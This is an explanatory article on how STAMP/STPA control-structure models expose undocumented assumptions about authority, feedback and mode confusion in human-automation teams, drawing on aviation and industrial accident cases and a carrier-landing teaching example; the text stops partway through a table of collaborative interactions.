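# How shared control-structure models reveal hidden assumptions in human-automation teams

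## What a control structure is and why assumptions about control go undocumented

A control structure is a model of who can command what in a system and what information each commander gets back. Safety engineers usually draw it with boxes for people, programs and organisations, down arrows for commands and up arrows for information. The model is part of STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory of why accidents happen. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the theory in 2004 in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* and expanded it into a book, *Engineering a Safer World*, in 2012. STAMP draws on the systems theory that engineers first applied to missile and early-warning systems in the 1950s and 1960s. Engineers in aviation, defence and car making now use methods derived from it to analyse hazards.

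Such models matter most where people work alongside automation. A pilot or plant operator today often supervises a program that directly controls the equipment, and relies on lights, labels and lever positions to tell whether the person or the program is in charge. Those signals can be false, and the cause may be an undocumented assumption, which is a belief that safe operation depends on but that no requirement, procedure or interface document states. The developers of the automation may believe a lever does one thing while the operators believe it does another, and the two groups may not discover the difference until they go over the same diagram.

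### A single loop

The smallest control structure has one controller, such as a room thermostat. In general, a controller is a person, program or organisation that issues commands to something and receives information about it. In this example, the heated room is the controlled process. Switching the heating on is a control action, a command that the controller can give. The temperature reading is feedback, the information that the controller receives.

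The remaining element is the process model, which is what the controller believes about the thing it controls. Leveson takes the need for one from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who held in 1956 that control requires a goal, a way to affect the system, a way to find out its state, and a model of it. A thermostat needs a model of only one or two variables, while air traffic control needs a very large one. When the controller is a program, "believes" is shorthand for the values of its variables. When the controller is a person, engineers usually call the process model a mental model. Thomas (2020), in *Introduction to STPA*, writes "beliefs" in the box.

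A controller uses this model to choose its commands, so a good decision rule produces a bad command if the model is false. According to Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, this usually happens because poor training or a software flaw makes the model wrong from the start, or because later feedback is incorrect, late or absent. Leveson cites Three Mile Island as one of several major accidents in which operators commanded a valve to move and got a signal that it had moved when it had not. The signal correctly showed that power had reached the valve, as the designers had wired it to do, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had moved.

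### A person above a program

Many operators now work in an arrangement of two control loops, one above the other, in which a person supervises a program and the program controls the machinery. Leveson and Thomas (2018) model an aircraft's wheel brakes this way in their handbook on STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the hazard analysis method that grew out of STAMP. The brakes are at the bottom. Above them is an electronic control unit, which pulses the brakes in a skid and can apply them automatically on landing or when the crew abandon a takeoff. The flight crew are at the top and can brake manually, arm the automatic braking or disarm it.

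Each of these powers depends on specific information. The control unit needs wheel speeds to detect a skid and signals from weight-on-wheels switches to detect a landing. The crew need to know about faults in the unit, since otherwise they have no basis for taking over.

The crew's position is harder than the unit's in one respect, because they need a mental model of the automation as well as the aircraft, including what the automation is doing now and what it will do next. The program needs some model of its interface with the crew. Leveson describes that interface, which includes displays, alarms and controls, as the means of keeping the two controllers' models consistent, and she warns that accidents can follow when the models diverge. Operators may also be able to bypass the program, for example through a direct reading of the process or a manual control, and the diagram should include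 those paths.

In a control-structure diagram, each controller has authority over whatever is directly below it. Air traffic control therefore appears above the flight crew, and a fuller diagram continues up through the airline to regulators and legislatures. The arrows represent functions, not necessarily physical connections, so a radio instruction from a controller to a pilot counts as much as a signal sent by cable. Leveson and Thomas stress that a downward arrow means only that someone has provided, or will provide, a way to send the command, and that the receiver may ignore it or never get it. The same caution applies to feedback arrows. Even so, Leveson and Thomas report that drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to make a flaw "painfully obvious". For example, a controller may have to give a command without the feedback needed to choose it, or two controllers may be able to send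 conflicting commands to one component with no way to notice.

### Accidents in which nothing broke

In a batch chemical reactor in England, a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the vessel and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the program should leave the controls as they were and sound an alarm. Once, the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil just after catalyst had been added, when the program had only begun to increase the cooling water. The program sounded the alarm and left all the controls unchanged, which kept the cooling water at a low rate. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

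Leveson retells this case because every component worked as specified, so more reliable parts would not have helped. The design lacked a constraint requiring water to flow whenever catalyst was flowing. Whoever wrote the instruction assumed that leaving the controls alone was safe at any moment, which was not true for this reactor.

STAMP treats safety as a control problem, in which a loss occurs because the human and automatic controllers did not keep the system's behaviour within safe limits. This can happen because a part breaks or because a controller acts on a false process model. The second cause is the central one for the study of people and automation. An Airbus A320 came down short of the runway at Bangalore after one pilot switched off his flight director, a guidance system, and assumed that the co-pilot would do the same. With both off, the automation would have held the airspeed.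 The co-pilot's was still on, so selecting a lower altitude put the aircraft into a different mode, open descent, which contributed to the crash. Leveson says that mismatches between belief and fact are the most frequent source of accidents, especially those that arise from interactions among components. Her paper gives examples but no count, so it is better evidence that such accidents happen than that they are the most common.

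Among the older methods, failure modes and effects analysis takes each component in turn and asks how it could fail and what would follow. A fault tree begins with the unwanted event and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Both suit machinery whose parts wear out at measurable rates. Software does not wear out, and Leveson is scathing about fault trees that contain a box marked "Software Fails", since the program in the reactor did exactly what its programmers intended. But this contrast comes from STAMP's own proponents, and it can make older practice seem to neglect people more than it does. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025), a NASA paper, points out that standard aircraft safety assessments do require analysts to describe how the crew will respond to each failure. However,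 these assessments treat the crew as responders to equipment failures, and the Bangalore crew had no such failure to respond to.

### Authority, responsibility and two meanings of "shared"

Authority is the power to issue a control action and have it take effect. Responsibility is the duty to ensure an outcome, whoever has the authority. In the braking example, the control unit has authority to brake on landing, while the crew are responsible for noticing if it brakes badly.

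Neogi and colleagues call that arrangement an authority–responsibility mismatch, and they expect more of it as machines take over functions from people. The mismatch creates work because whoever is responsible must now monitor whoever has the authority. Their example is an automated hover mode for electric aircraft that take off vertically. Designers proposed the mode after studies found the aircraft hard to control during the change from wing lift to vertical lift. It could engage by itself below a certain ground speed, or it could command the deceleration towards a hover point. Some versions could leave the pilot less aware of what the aircraft is doing, so the pilot would have to check the displays often to keep the flight safe.

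Monitoring also has limits. The same paper summarises a Pennsylvania State University simulation of a delivery service with five electric aircraft and sixty flights in a day. The researchers introduced one failing battery, and no form of monitoring detected it with perfect accuracy. Accuracy depended heavily on who on the team had which information and when they checked. The agents were computational, so the results are better evidence of the limits that timing and information impose than of how human attention works.

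"Shared" has two senses that are easy to confuse, though either can apply without the other. Shared control means several controllers act on one process, as when a crew and a control unit can both apply the brakes. A shared model is one control structure that engineers, developers and operators build or review together, as when pilots and brake programmers go through the same braking diagram.

Shared control has a poor record in at least one industry. Leveson cites a study of steelmaking by Leplat, in which 67 percent of technical incidents with material damage occurred where the work of different parties overlapped, although such areas made up a small part of the total. Newer designs also share control in more complicated ways than a person supervising a program. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) contrasts the human supervisor,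 who sets a goal and intervenes when necessary, with team-like arrangements whose members establish roles and change who has authority as they go.

The evidence for shared models at this level is mostly testimony. Leveson says companies have found that a common model helps human factors experts, software engineers and hardware engineers communicate, but she names no company. A NASA-funded project led by Collins Aerospace provides slightly firmer evidence. Its members kept their requirements, assumptions and models for a pilot and an autonomous co-pilot in one central repository, and according to Neogi and colleagues this let them catch conflicting assumptions as they refined who would do what. The repository was a formal architecture model, not a STAMP diagram, so the project supports using a common model in general more than using a STAMP diagram in particular.

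### How assumptions about control go unwritten

Organisations tend to leave safety assumptions undocumented by accident, because each team writes requirements for its own part and a belief about a neighbouring part has no obvious document to go in. A Milstar satellite was lost because of bad data on a software load tape. Nobody had tested the software with the actual tape; everyone had assumed that someone else was doing so, and the groups' closest common manager was far up the hierarchy. In 1994, American fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The surveillance officer thought she was tracking aircraft only south of the 36th parallel, while the controller for the area to the north thought she was tracking them there too. Leveson groups both cases under poor coordination among controllers. In each, the mistaken belief was about who was doing a job, and each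 party could have been diligent in what it took to be its own work.

A supplier who specifies only one side of an interface can produce the same gap in hardware and software. The Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown, when the software had to shut off the descent engines. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. Leveson and Thomas suggest this may be because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage. The software engineers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor. It treated the false signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

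The division between designers and operators is partly institutional. Neogi and colleagues note that when analysts write down how a crew is expected to respond to a failure, a separate human factors team does the analysis behind that expectation. After the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, aviation authorities asked two standards committees, one for each speciality, to work on connecting the two fields, but the industry still has no well-established document on how to validate the expected responses. The certification rules also assume the traditional relationship, in which the aircraft is a tool and the pilot is responsible for it, and nobody had much need to state that assumption while it was true of every aircraft.

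Assumptions also go undocumented because people and software can use the same term for different things. In 1995, the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, wanted a radio beacon called Rozo, which their approach chart identified as "R". In the flight computer, "R" called up a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Words for states cause the same trouble. On many aircraft the reversers, which redirect engine thrust to slow the landing roll, will deploy only "on the ground". To a pilot this means that the aircraft has touched down, but a program may require that the weight-on-wheels switches have closed. When a Tupolev landed very softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012, it touched down without closing the switches. The crew, who according to Leveson and Thomas expected the reversers to deploy as they always did, called for high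 engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated forwards instead and eventually hit a highway embankment.

Words about control are at least as ambiguous. Suppose a panel has a light marked "engaged". A developer might think this means that the autopilot program is calculating commands. An integration engineer might think it means that those commands are reaching the control surfaces, and a pilot might think it means that it is all right to let go. "On" and "manual" are ambiguous in the same way. "Manual" could mean that the program has stopped issuing commands, or only that it now follows a human's settings. The developer, engineer and pilot can all approve a document that says "the light shall illuminate when the system is engaged". Their disagreement becomes visible when someone has to draw the arrow from the light to the pilot in the control-structure model and specify what information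 it represents.

An assumption can also be correct and documented at first, then become false. At the Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, tests had shown that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst. The catalyst's composition changed over the years, and nobody repeated the tests. In 2014 the two reacted during a restart and the reactor exploded. This case, which Leveson analyses at length, complicates the idea that a shared model reveals hidden beliefs. Designers and operators all believed that a runaway reaction was impossible, so putting them around one diagram would have exposed no conflict. The diagram would have helped only if it led someone to ask what the belief was based on and whether that still held, which is a reason to combine the drawing with a method of questioning.

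### Kinds of evidence

Different kinds of evidence bear on whether such a method works and when an interface misleads people about who is in control. Formal models let analysts check every state of a mathematical description for one in which the display and the real holder of authority disagree, though they cannot establish that the description matches the machine or that an operator would be fooled. Case studies made before operation, such as one on the XQ-58A, an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, can show that analysts found an assumption while there was still time to change the design, but not that an accident would otherwise have followed. Accident investigations establish that a misleading signal played a part in real harm, but investigators work with hindsight and see only the cases that ended badly. Measuring how often operators misjudge the automation, and under what conditions,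 requires experiments, which usually use simulators and a limited set of tasks. Determining whether the findings come from the method or from the analysts' skill requires evaluations of the method itself, which compare it with older techniques or have separate teams repeat an analysis.

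## How a control-structure analysis finds an undocumented assumption, step by step

STPA has four steps. Analysts agree on the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, draw the control structure, list the commands that would be unsafe in some situation, and explain how each of those commands could come about. The steps reveal hidden assumptions, although none is a search for them, because analysts must answer questions they could leave open in an ordinary requirements document, such as who may issue a command and which of two conflicting commands takes priority.

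Leveson and Thomas describe a weapons test that shows what can happen when nobody asks who controls each decision. Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles, and one pilot, following the test plan, aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute a better-placed missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. The pilot decided when to fire, but the software could override the pilot's choice of missile.

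### Losses and hazards

A loss is anything that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as a death, a wrecked aircraft or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Analysts include only states that designers can control. Wind may affect how many people a radioactive release harms, but only the release is a hazard, because engineers can't control the wind. Hazards should not mention components at this stage. A team that writes down "brake failure" will look for broken brakes and may miss the case in which working brakes never receive a command.

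The team then turns each hazard into a constraint. If the hazard is that aircraft come too close together, one constraint is that the system must detect the violation and prevent a collision. Leveson and Thomas deliberately leave out how the system will do this, to avoid settling the design too early. The constraint also leaves out who is responsible, so each party could leave detection to another, much as everyone left testing the Milstar tape to someone else. The first question about control is therefore who has the duty to enforce each constraint, and the next step has to answer it.

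Listing losses can itself expose a disagreement. A developer who thinks only about crashes on landing may regard an abandoned landing as always safe, while an operator who also thinks about fuel will not. Analysts following the handbook write down any losses they exclude, so the operator can see what was left out and object.

### Who may command, and what they hear back

In the second step, the team derives the control structure from the constraints. The team gives each controller responsibilities and works out which commands those responsibilities require. It then asks what the controller must believe to choose a command and what feedback would support that belief.

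In the aircraft braking example, the control unit must be able to tell when the crew have abandoned a takeoff, and Leveson and Thomas suggest the angle of the throttle lever as one source of this information. Once the team draws an arrow for this signal, the model includes the assumption that pulling the lever back means the crew want to stop. Pilots may think of the lever only as an engine control, not as a signal to the brakes. They are the people who can say whether they ever pull it back during a takeoff for some other reason.

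For each downward arrow, the analyst asks who may issue the command, then checks whether a matching upward arrow shows how the sender learns that the command took effect. Vague labels don't give enough detail to answer these questions. The handbook warns against labeling arrows "Command" or "Status" and asks for the specific information, such as wheel speed. It also asks teams to record next to the diagram any assumptions that don't fit in a short label.

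The team must also distinguish authority from influence. A pilot who declares an emergency triggers a response from air traffic control but has no authority over it. Air traffic control does have authority over pilots, but a pilot may disobey an instruction when safety requires it and has final authority over the aircraft. The answer to "Who is in control?" can therefore differ between the aircraft and the airspace. Leveson and Thomas say that mistakes about this usually have little effect on the results. If the team draws a command as feedback, they will miss it in the third step, but in the fourth they will ask what happens when that feedback is late or missing and arrive at the same scenario. When two controllers can command the same equipment, each may also hold beliefs about what the other will do, and researchers have developed separate methods for this problem.

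### Four forms of unsafe command

The third step is to identify when each command in the diagram would lead to a hazard. A controller can cause a hazard by withholding a command, giving it when it should not, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continuing it for too long or not long enough. Leveson and Thomas apply these four categories to both programs and people, as in their braking example.

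| Form | Automatic braking program: apply the brakes | Flight crew: switch off the brake control unit |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Does not brake during the landing roll, although armed | Leave the unit on when the brakes behave abnormally |
| Given | Brakes during a normal takeoff | Switch it off when they need anti-skid and the brakes are working normally |
| Wrong time or order | Brakes too late after touchdown | Switch it off before automatic braking or anti-skid has finished |
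| Wrong duration | Stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | Not applicable, because switching off has no duration |

The handbook calls the four forms provably complete. Within the second form, analysts also check whether a command could have the wrong amount or direction, as when the brakes act harder on one side and turn the aircraft. But analysts still have to think of the situations themselves, such as the landing roll, a wet runway or an abandoned takeoff, and they can miss some.

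A full entry names the controller, the form, the command, the situation and the hazard. The situation must be the true one, not the controller's belief about it. For example, the team would write "the program brakes during a normal takeoff" rather than "the program brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing". This rule helps the team find assumptions because it keeps fact and belief separate until the team can compare them. Once the true situation is recorded, the team can ask who would think the command was right at that moment, and why.

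Under another rule, analysts must keep an entry even if a safeguard exists. The crew can brake by hand if the automatic braking does nothing, but the entry stays because STPA considers the worst case. If analysts deleted it, they would be assuming, without saying so, that the crew will notice the missing deceleration and react in time.

Finally, the team inverts each entry to get a constraint on the controller. Several of the handbook's constraints contain blanks. One requires automatic braking to start within a "to be determined" number of seconds of touchdown. Someone then has to supply the number, and pilots can compare it with how long they would wait before braking manually.

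### From the command to the belief behind it

The fourth step identifies loss scenarios. Some explain why a controller would give an unsafe command or withhold a necessary one. Others explain why a correct command would have no effect or the wrong effect.

Suppose the automatic braking program does not brake during the landing roll. The hardware may have failed, the decision rule may be wrong, another controller may have sent a bad instruction, or the process model may be false. To examine the last possibility, analysts identify an error in the process model that would explain the behaviour, then look for what could cause it. The program would not brake if its process model indicated that the aircraft had already stopped. This might happen because the measured wheel speed can briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid function is working. The sensor reading would be accurate, but the designers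 would have assumed, perhaps without writing it down, that the aircraft is stationary whenever its wheels are.

Leveson and Thomas say analysts must trace each scenario to a cause. The first version of one of their examples ends at "the touchdown indication is not received", with a note that someone still has to explain why. The finished version lists wheels skimming over a wet runway, a delay from filtering the signal, conflicting signals in a crosswind, and failed sensors or switches. They also warn against listing such causes without the story that connects them, because analysts who write only "wheel speed sensor failure" are back to looking at one broken part at a time.

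Scenarios in which commands have no effect reveal different assumptions. A controller with no feedback about the result often assumes that the last command worked. The braking program might withhold a command on the assumption that an earlier one is already slowing the aircraft. Commands can also conflict. If someone has switched the system to an alternate mode that bypasses the program, the program's command to apply the brakes has no effect. For any equipment that takes commands from more than one source, the team has to ask which command takes priority, who decided that, and whether everyone who can send a command knows the answer. The substitution feature in the missile test was a priority rule, and the pilot apparently did not know it existed.

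### The extension for human controllers

The standard model of a controller, with a decision rule and a process model, suits a program whose variables the developers can list, but it is less helpful for people. Green, Vernacchia and colleagues describe the model as generic and "not specific to humans" in *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (2016), slides from a collaboration between General Motors and MIT. In *Engineering for humans*, a 2017 MIT master's thesis, Megan France makes the related criticism that STPA required analysts to look for the conditions behind an "error" but gave them little guidance on why people behave as they do. France developed an extension that John Thomas had suggested to fill that gap.

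The extension divides the human controller into three parts, and *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* (Stoll, 2020) sets out a question that analysts ask about each. The first is how the operator chose what to do, which may depend on skills, goals or time pressure. The second is what the operator knew or believed about the system, and the third is how the operator came to believe it, whether through feedback, training, past experience or a false idea held from the start. Analysts work backwards from an unsafe action to explain why it could have seemed right at the time. For example, *Engineering for Humans* (France and Thomas, 2017) uses the extension to examine how pilots control an aircraft's pitch while recovering from a stall, with scenarios from the loss of Air France 447.

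Thomas (2018), in *A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions*, divides the second question into beliefs about the automation's state, including its mode, beliefs about its behaviour, and beliefs about the environment. His example is a self-parking car, and the unsafe action is that the driver does not brake when the computer fails to react to an obstacle. The driver may think the parking system is on when it is off (a false belief about state), or know it is on but wrongly expect it to brake (a false belief about behaviour). The driver may also have missed the obstacle, or seen it without realising that the car will hit it (a false belief about the environment).

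The analysts then ask how each belief arose. In one of Thomas's scenarios, the driver briefly took hold of the steering wheel to steer while the system was on, and did not realise that this had switched the system off. This is mode confusion, a false belief about which mode the automation is in or what the mode does.

An accurate indicator can correct a driver's belief about the automation's state without correcting their belief about its behaviour. Thomas quotes Volvo's explanation that City Safety, standard on its XC60, did not include pedestrian detection, which the company sold separately. A driver could know that City Safety was present and still be wrong about what it would brake for. France's thesis compares four versions of automated parking with increasing automation. The first only steers, the second also brakes, the third also shifts gear and accelerates, and the fourth also detects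 and responds to objects. A driver who moves from the second version to the first might still expect the car to brake because the previous version did.

The feedback that updates a person's beliefs may not come from a display. At the University of Graz, the rudder pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although identical pedals lasted in the real aircraft. According to Leveson and Thomas, the simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, so pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. An analyst who drew only lights and instruments as feedback would have missed this movement, but a pilot taking part in the analysis might have mentioned it.

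Stoll, who applied the extension to a German Aerospace Center project, recommends listing the operator's possible beliefs once, from the control structure, and reusing that list for every unsafe action. This makes the search more systematic, but someone still has to recognise which beliefs are likely. Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, warns that analysts without training in human factors may miss critical interactions, and adds that engineers frequently think they can spot such flaws simply because they are human. Harrington offers templates for loss scenarios and extends France's work to managers and organisations. The templates are demonstrated on one healthcare case, laboratory tests sold over the counter, which shows that people can use them but not how much they would help an average team. France's proposal relies less on a single well-trained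 analyst, because it presents the model as a framework for dialogue between human factors experts and other engineers.

### A landing abandoned with little fuel

Thomas analyzes the program and the person together in an example from *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, a set of slides written with Ryan Bowers of the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron. The example involves an uncrewed aircraft such as the X-47B, which lands itself on an aircraft carrier and operates alongside crewed aircraft. It is a teaching example, not an actual incident.

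The control structure has a remote operator at the top, an autonomous controller in the middle and the physical aircraft below. The controller can abort a landing, which naval aviators call a waveoff, and the operator can order it to land anyway. The loss to prevent is that of the aircraft, and the relevant hazard is that the aircraft stays in the air without enough fuel for another landing attempt.

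Analysts first check the waveoff command against the four forms. Withholding the command could be unsafe if, for instance, the deck is not clear. Giving it could also be unsafe, as in the slides' example of the autonomous controller aborting the landing when fuel is too low.

The program might do this because it estimates that the crosswind, the wind blowing across the landing path, is too strong. Its rule is to abort immediately in that case. It has no crosswind measurement, so it infers the crosswind from sideslip, the aircraft's sideways motion through the air, which it measures while still at altitude. If the sideslip there is high, the program treats the wind at the landing site as too strong. It has followed its rule correctly and the sideslip reading is accurate, but that reading doesn't measure the wind at the deck.

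The operator could still force a landing, so the analysts apply the same four forms to that command. The unsafe action is that the operator does not give the command when fuel is too low, because they expect the aircraft to land without help. The operator knows that fuel is low and has received a report that the crosswind on the ground is acceptable. The autonomous controller's feedback does not include crosswind, so it gives the operator no sign that the program's assessment differs from the report. The automation has even confirmed the landing, but without taking crosswind into account.

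The human-controller extension shows that the operator's mistake was a false belief about the program's behaviour, namely that it would land in these conditions. The operator's beliefs about the state of the aircraft (fuel is low) and the environment (the surface crosswind is acceptable) were both true. A more accurate wind report would therefore not have helped, and might have made the operator more confident in the wrong conclusion.

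The program then aborts the landing without warning. The operator may request another landing, which the program will abort for the same reason, and each attempt uses fuel and delays the order to land. The table lists the assumptions behind this sequence. Bowers and Thomas list the flaws but do not prescribe remedies, so the last column gives one inferred change that would address each flaw. Some of the entries for who holds an assumption are also inferred from the example.

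| Assumption | Who holds it | What contradicts it | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideslip at altitude indicates the crosswind at the landing site | Software developers | The report from the surface says that the crosswind is acceptable | Give the program a crosswind measurement from the landing site |
| A separate crosswind measurement would be redundant | Designers of the sensors and feedback | The program and the operator reach opposite conclusions about the same landing | Show the operator the crosswind value that the program is using and where it comes from |
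| A high crosswind estimate justifies an immediate abort | Developers of the decision rule | A later measurement at lower altitude may differ, and an abort uses fuel that the aircraft cannot spare | Wait for the lower measurement where safe, and set an explicit priority between crosswind and fuel |
| A landing confirmation means that the aircraft will land | Remote operator | The confirmation did not consider crosswind, and the program can still abort | State which conditions the confirmation covers, and warn the operator before an abort |
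| Requesting the landing again will solve the problem | Remote operator, or whoever wrote the procedure | The same rule and the same input will produce another abort | Display the reason for the abort, and specify when the operator should force a landing |

The third row includes a "bad permanence assumption" (the slides' term) in the ranking of crosswind against low fuel. This seems to mean that the software treats the crosswind as lasting, although wind, unlike the loss of fuel, can change from moment to moment.

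The team would also need to analyze every change in the last column. If the procedure requires the operator to force a landing when fuel falls below a certain level, forcing one in a dangerously strong crosswind becomes a new unsafe command. The team must find out whether the operator's order overrides the program's abort, and how the operator would know that it had.

Thomas wrote the example to teach the method, so it cannot show that a team would have found these flaws in an unfamiliar design. It does show that the program's rule and the operator's procedure could each pass a test against its own specification and still conflict.

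### Recording an assumption and checking it later

Some assumptions have to remain even after the design is corrected. The aircraft may still depend on an accurate wind report or on an operator who responds within a certain time. Leveson tracks these assumptions in an intent specification, a document that links each safety constraint to the hazard behind it and to the design features that enforce it, with the assumptions written alongside.

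Leveson wrote a specification for TCAS, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend if a collision threatens. An instruction to manoeuvre could be dangerous during takeoff, so the specification requires a mode in which pilots see the traffic warnings but not the instructions. Directly below that requirement, Leveson recorded the assumption that pilots will use the mode only during takeoff, or on final approach to parallel runways when two aircraft come close to each other. The mode creates a new hazard because a pilot who leaves it on in cruise won't receive instructions for avoiding a collision. Since the assumption is recorded, an airline knows to check its flight data for use of the mode at other times.

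Leveson calls checks of this kind assumption-based leading indicators, signs that a system is becoming more dangerous before anyone has been hurt. For each one, Leveson and Thomas want a written record of the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what to do if it turns out to be false. Designers should first try to make the assumption hold through what Leveson and Thomas call a shaping action, such as a physical interlock. A hedging action, such as an automatic shutdown, prepares for the assumption failing anyway. Some assumptions need checking only after a particular change, called a signpost. For TCAS, a signpost might be an increase in air traffic density.

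In the carrier example, suppose the designers keep sideslip as a backup for estimating crosswind. The entry could require the estimate to agree with the measured wind at the deck to within a stated margin. Engineers would compare the two after every trial landing, and again whenever the software or the type of ship changed. If the difference exceeded the margin, they would stop the program from aborting on sideslip alone. The operator's belief needs an entry too, and engineers could test it in a simulator by asking operators what they expect the aircraft to do next.

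The midair collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 shows what can happen when nobody makes such checks. The designers of TCAS had no practical way to send its instructions to air traffic controllers on the ground. They therefore assumed that pilots would obey TCAS if it conflicted with a controller, and that the co-pilot would tell the controller by radio. They also relied on airlines to train pilots in this rule and on two controllers being on duty. Leveson and Thomas report that the Swiss control centre had been working with fewer than two at night for some time, and that the airline involved had not been training its pilots to follow TCAS over a controller for a long time. Nobody knows whether pilots had ignored TCAS before, because nobody had checked. Maintenance work had also disabled the controller's audible collision alert without his knowledge, so he could not rely on its silence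 to mean that no aircraft were in conflict.

Leveson and Thomas present these as indicators that someone could have caught. The staffing and training would have been easy to check, but a large system rests on many assumptions, and it takes hindsight to know that these were the ones that mattered. To reduce the work of checking, the handbook recommends enforcing as many assumptions as possible through design and using signposts to limit the checking of the rest. Because people are reluctant to act on bad news, it also recommends that organisations agree on the response before an indicator appears. They may need to give the monitoring to someone outside the project, since bad news would disrupt the project's schedule.

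### What nobody thought to draw

One objection is that a model contains only what its makers put in it. If the team for the carrier aircraft believes that sideslip and crosswind are interchangeable, it may draw a single arrow marked "crosswind", and the assumption will be as hard to see in the diagram as it was in the code.

Stoll replies that every safety analysis relies on a model of the system, and that without a drawn model, engineers use one in their heads, which can be just as wrong. A drawing at least stays the same from one day to the next, and specialists in each part of the system can look at it and disagree. Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, make the same contrast, describing STPA as analysis of a functional model, "not in head". The procedure also catches some omissions. In the fourth step, analysts have to identify where each piece of feedback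 comes from, so whoever traces the "crosswind" arrow to a sensor would find that the sensor measures sideslip.

That reply works best for gaps next to something already in the diagram. A team can easily see that a command has no feedback arrow, but no visible gap reveals a missing controller, such as a maintenance crew who can disable an alarm. Stoll acknowledges that STPA itself assumes that the team has identified every constraint needed to prevent the losses and that no necessary command is missing at the outset. Stoll considers both assumptions reasonable for a whole aircraft, whose main functions engineers understand well. They are less reliable for a new kind of partnership between people and software, where nobody yet knows all the functions. Leveson and Thomas add that a control structure does not normally show purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or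 how a fire would spread, so a team needs other methods for those.

The four steps will not supply facts that no participant knows, so the choice of participants strongly affects which assumptions come out. Bowers and Thomas advise inviting the test team, operators and system specialists, preferably in person, and including people who know STPA if possible. In the carrier example, a software developer could explain that the program uses sideslip, but the group might need someone who has landed on a ship to point out that the wind at altitude can be quite different from the wind at the deck.

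## Methods for teams in which controllers share or transfer authority

STPA examines each controller's commands separately, but some hazards arise only from the combination of two controllers' actions. In the Bangalore crash, whether one pilot could safely switch off his flight director depended on whether the co-pilot also switched off his.

An analyst can record this in ordinary STPA by including the co-pilot's setting in the situation, as in "the pilot switches off his flight director while the co-pilot's is still on". But the analyst has to think of it unprompted, because none of the four forms of unsafe command leads to a question about the other pilot. Kopeikin and colleagues call STPA powerful but say that it needs more guidance to handle such interactions systematically. The extensions for teams supply that guidance. An expert could have found the same hazards without the extensions,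 so the new findings their inventors report don't prove that the extensions were needed.

### Both act, or neither does

Two controllers can both act when only one should, as in the missile test, where the pilot chose one missile and the software chose another. They can also both fail to act, as in the Black Hawk case, where the surveillance officer and the controller for the northern area each left the same tracking job to the other.

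When two controllers each believe the other is in charge, the problem is hard to spot from outside because, for a while, they behave just like two controllers who have agreed that nothing needs doing. Conflicting commands are easier to spot because they have a visible effect, such as an aircraft that does not land when commanded to.

### STPA-Coordination

Kip Johnson, a doctoral student of Leveson's, developed the earlier of two main extensions, STPA-Coordination, in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017). It starts from the premise that when the decisions of several parties depend on one another, safety comes partly from how well they coordinate. The method adds steps in which analysts ask how coordination could lead to an unsafe command. They look for four cases of flawed coordination and examine nine elements of each relationship.

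*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to drone operations. The elements it lists include authority, communication, feedback, predictability and common understanding. In the carrier landing example, a team that asked only about authority would draw the program's power to abort correctly but miss the misunderstanding. If the team also asked about communication, predictability and common understanding, it would find the missing warning and learn what "landing confirmed" means to each side.

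Johnson applied STPA-Coordination to a plan to bring uncrewed aircraft into military and civil flight operations, and it produced hazardous scenarios and recommendations that were missing from an official hazard analysis. A companion method for investigating accidents did similarly well when compared with government reports on a 2003 friendly-fire incident involving a Patriot missile in Iraq. Johnson calls the results promising, which seems fair. Johnson invented the method and also carried out both comparisons, so the extra findings may partly reflect Johnson's own knowledge of coordination.

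Later work has come largely from the same group of researchers. Johnson co-authored Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2025), *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination*, which applies the method to teams of people and autonomous systems. Johnson also supervised Matarazzo's (2025) thesis, *Safety-driven Concept Development using System Theoretic Process Analysis Extended for Coordination*, which analysed an autonomous satellite system at the Air Force Research Laboratory and derived 139 design constraints. That number indicates how much an engineering team would have to process, but not how many of the constraints the designers would otherwise have overlooked. In Matarazzo's study one controller was above another in the hierarchy, so the method can also be used when controllers are not equals.

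### Nine ways in which controllers work together

Kopeikin and colleagues first described what teams do by defining nine collaborative interactions in the terms of STAMP. The table gives a plain-language description of each, with an example from an invented mission in which a pilot flies alongside two uncrewed aircraft.

| Interaction | What it involves | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | Controllers keep their process models consistent | The pilot and the program both have the second aircraft down as low on fuel |
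| Lateral coordination | Controllers deal with each other directly, without a command from one to the other | The two uncrewed aircraft settle which of them will search which valley |
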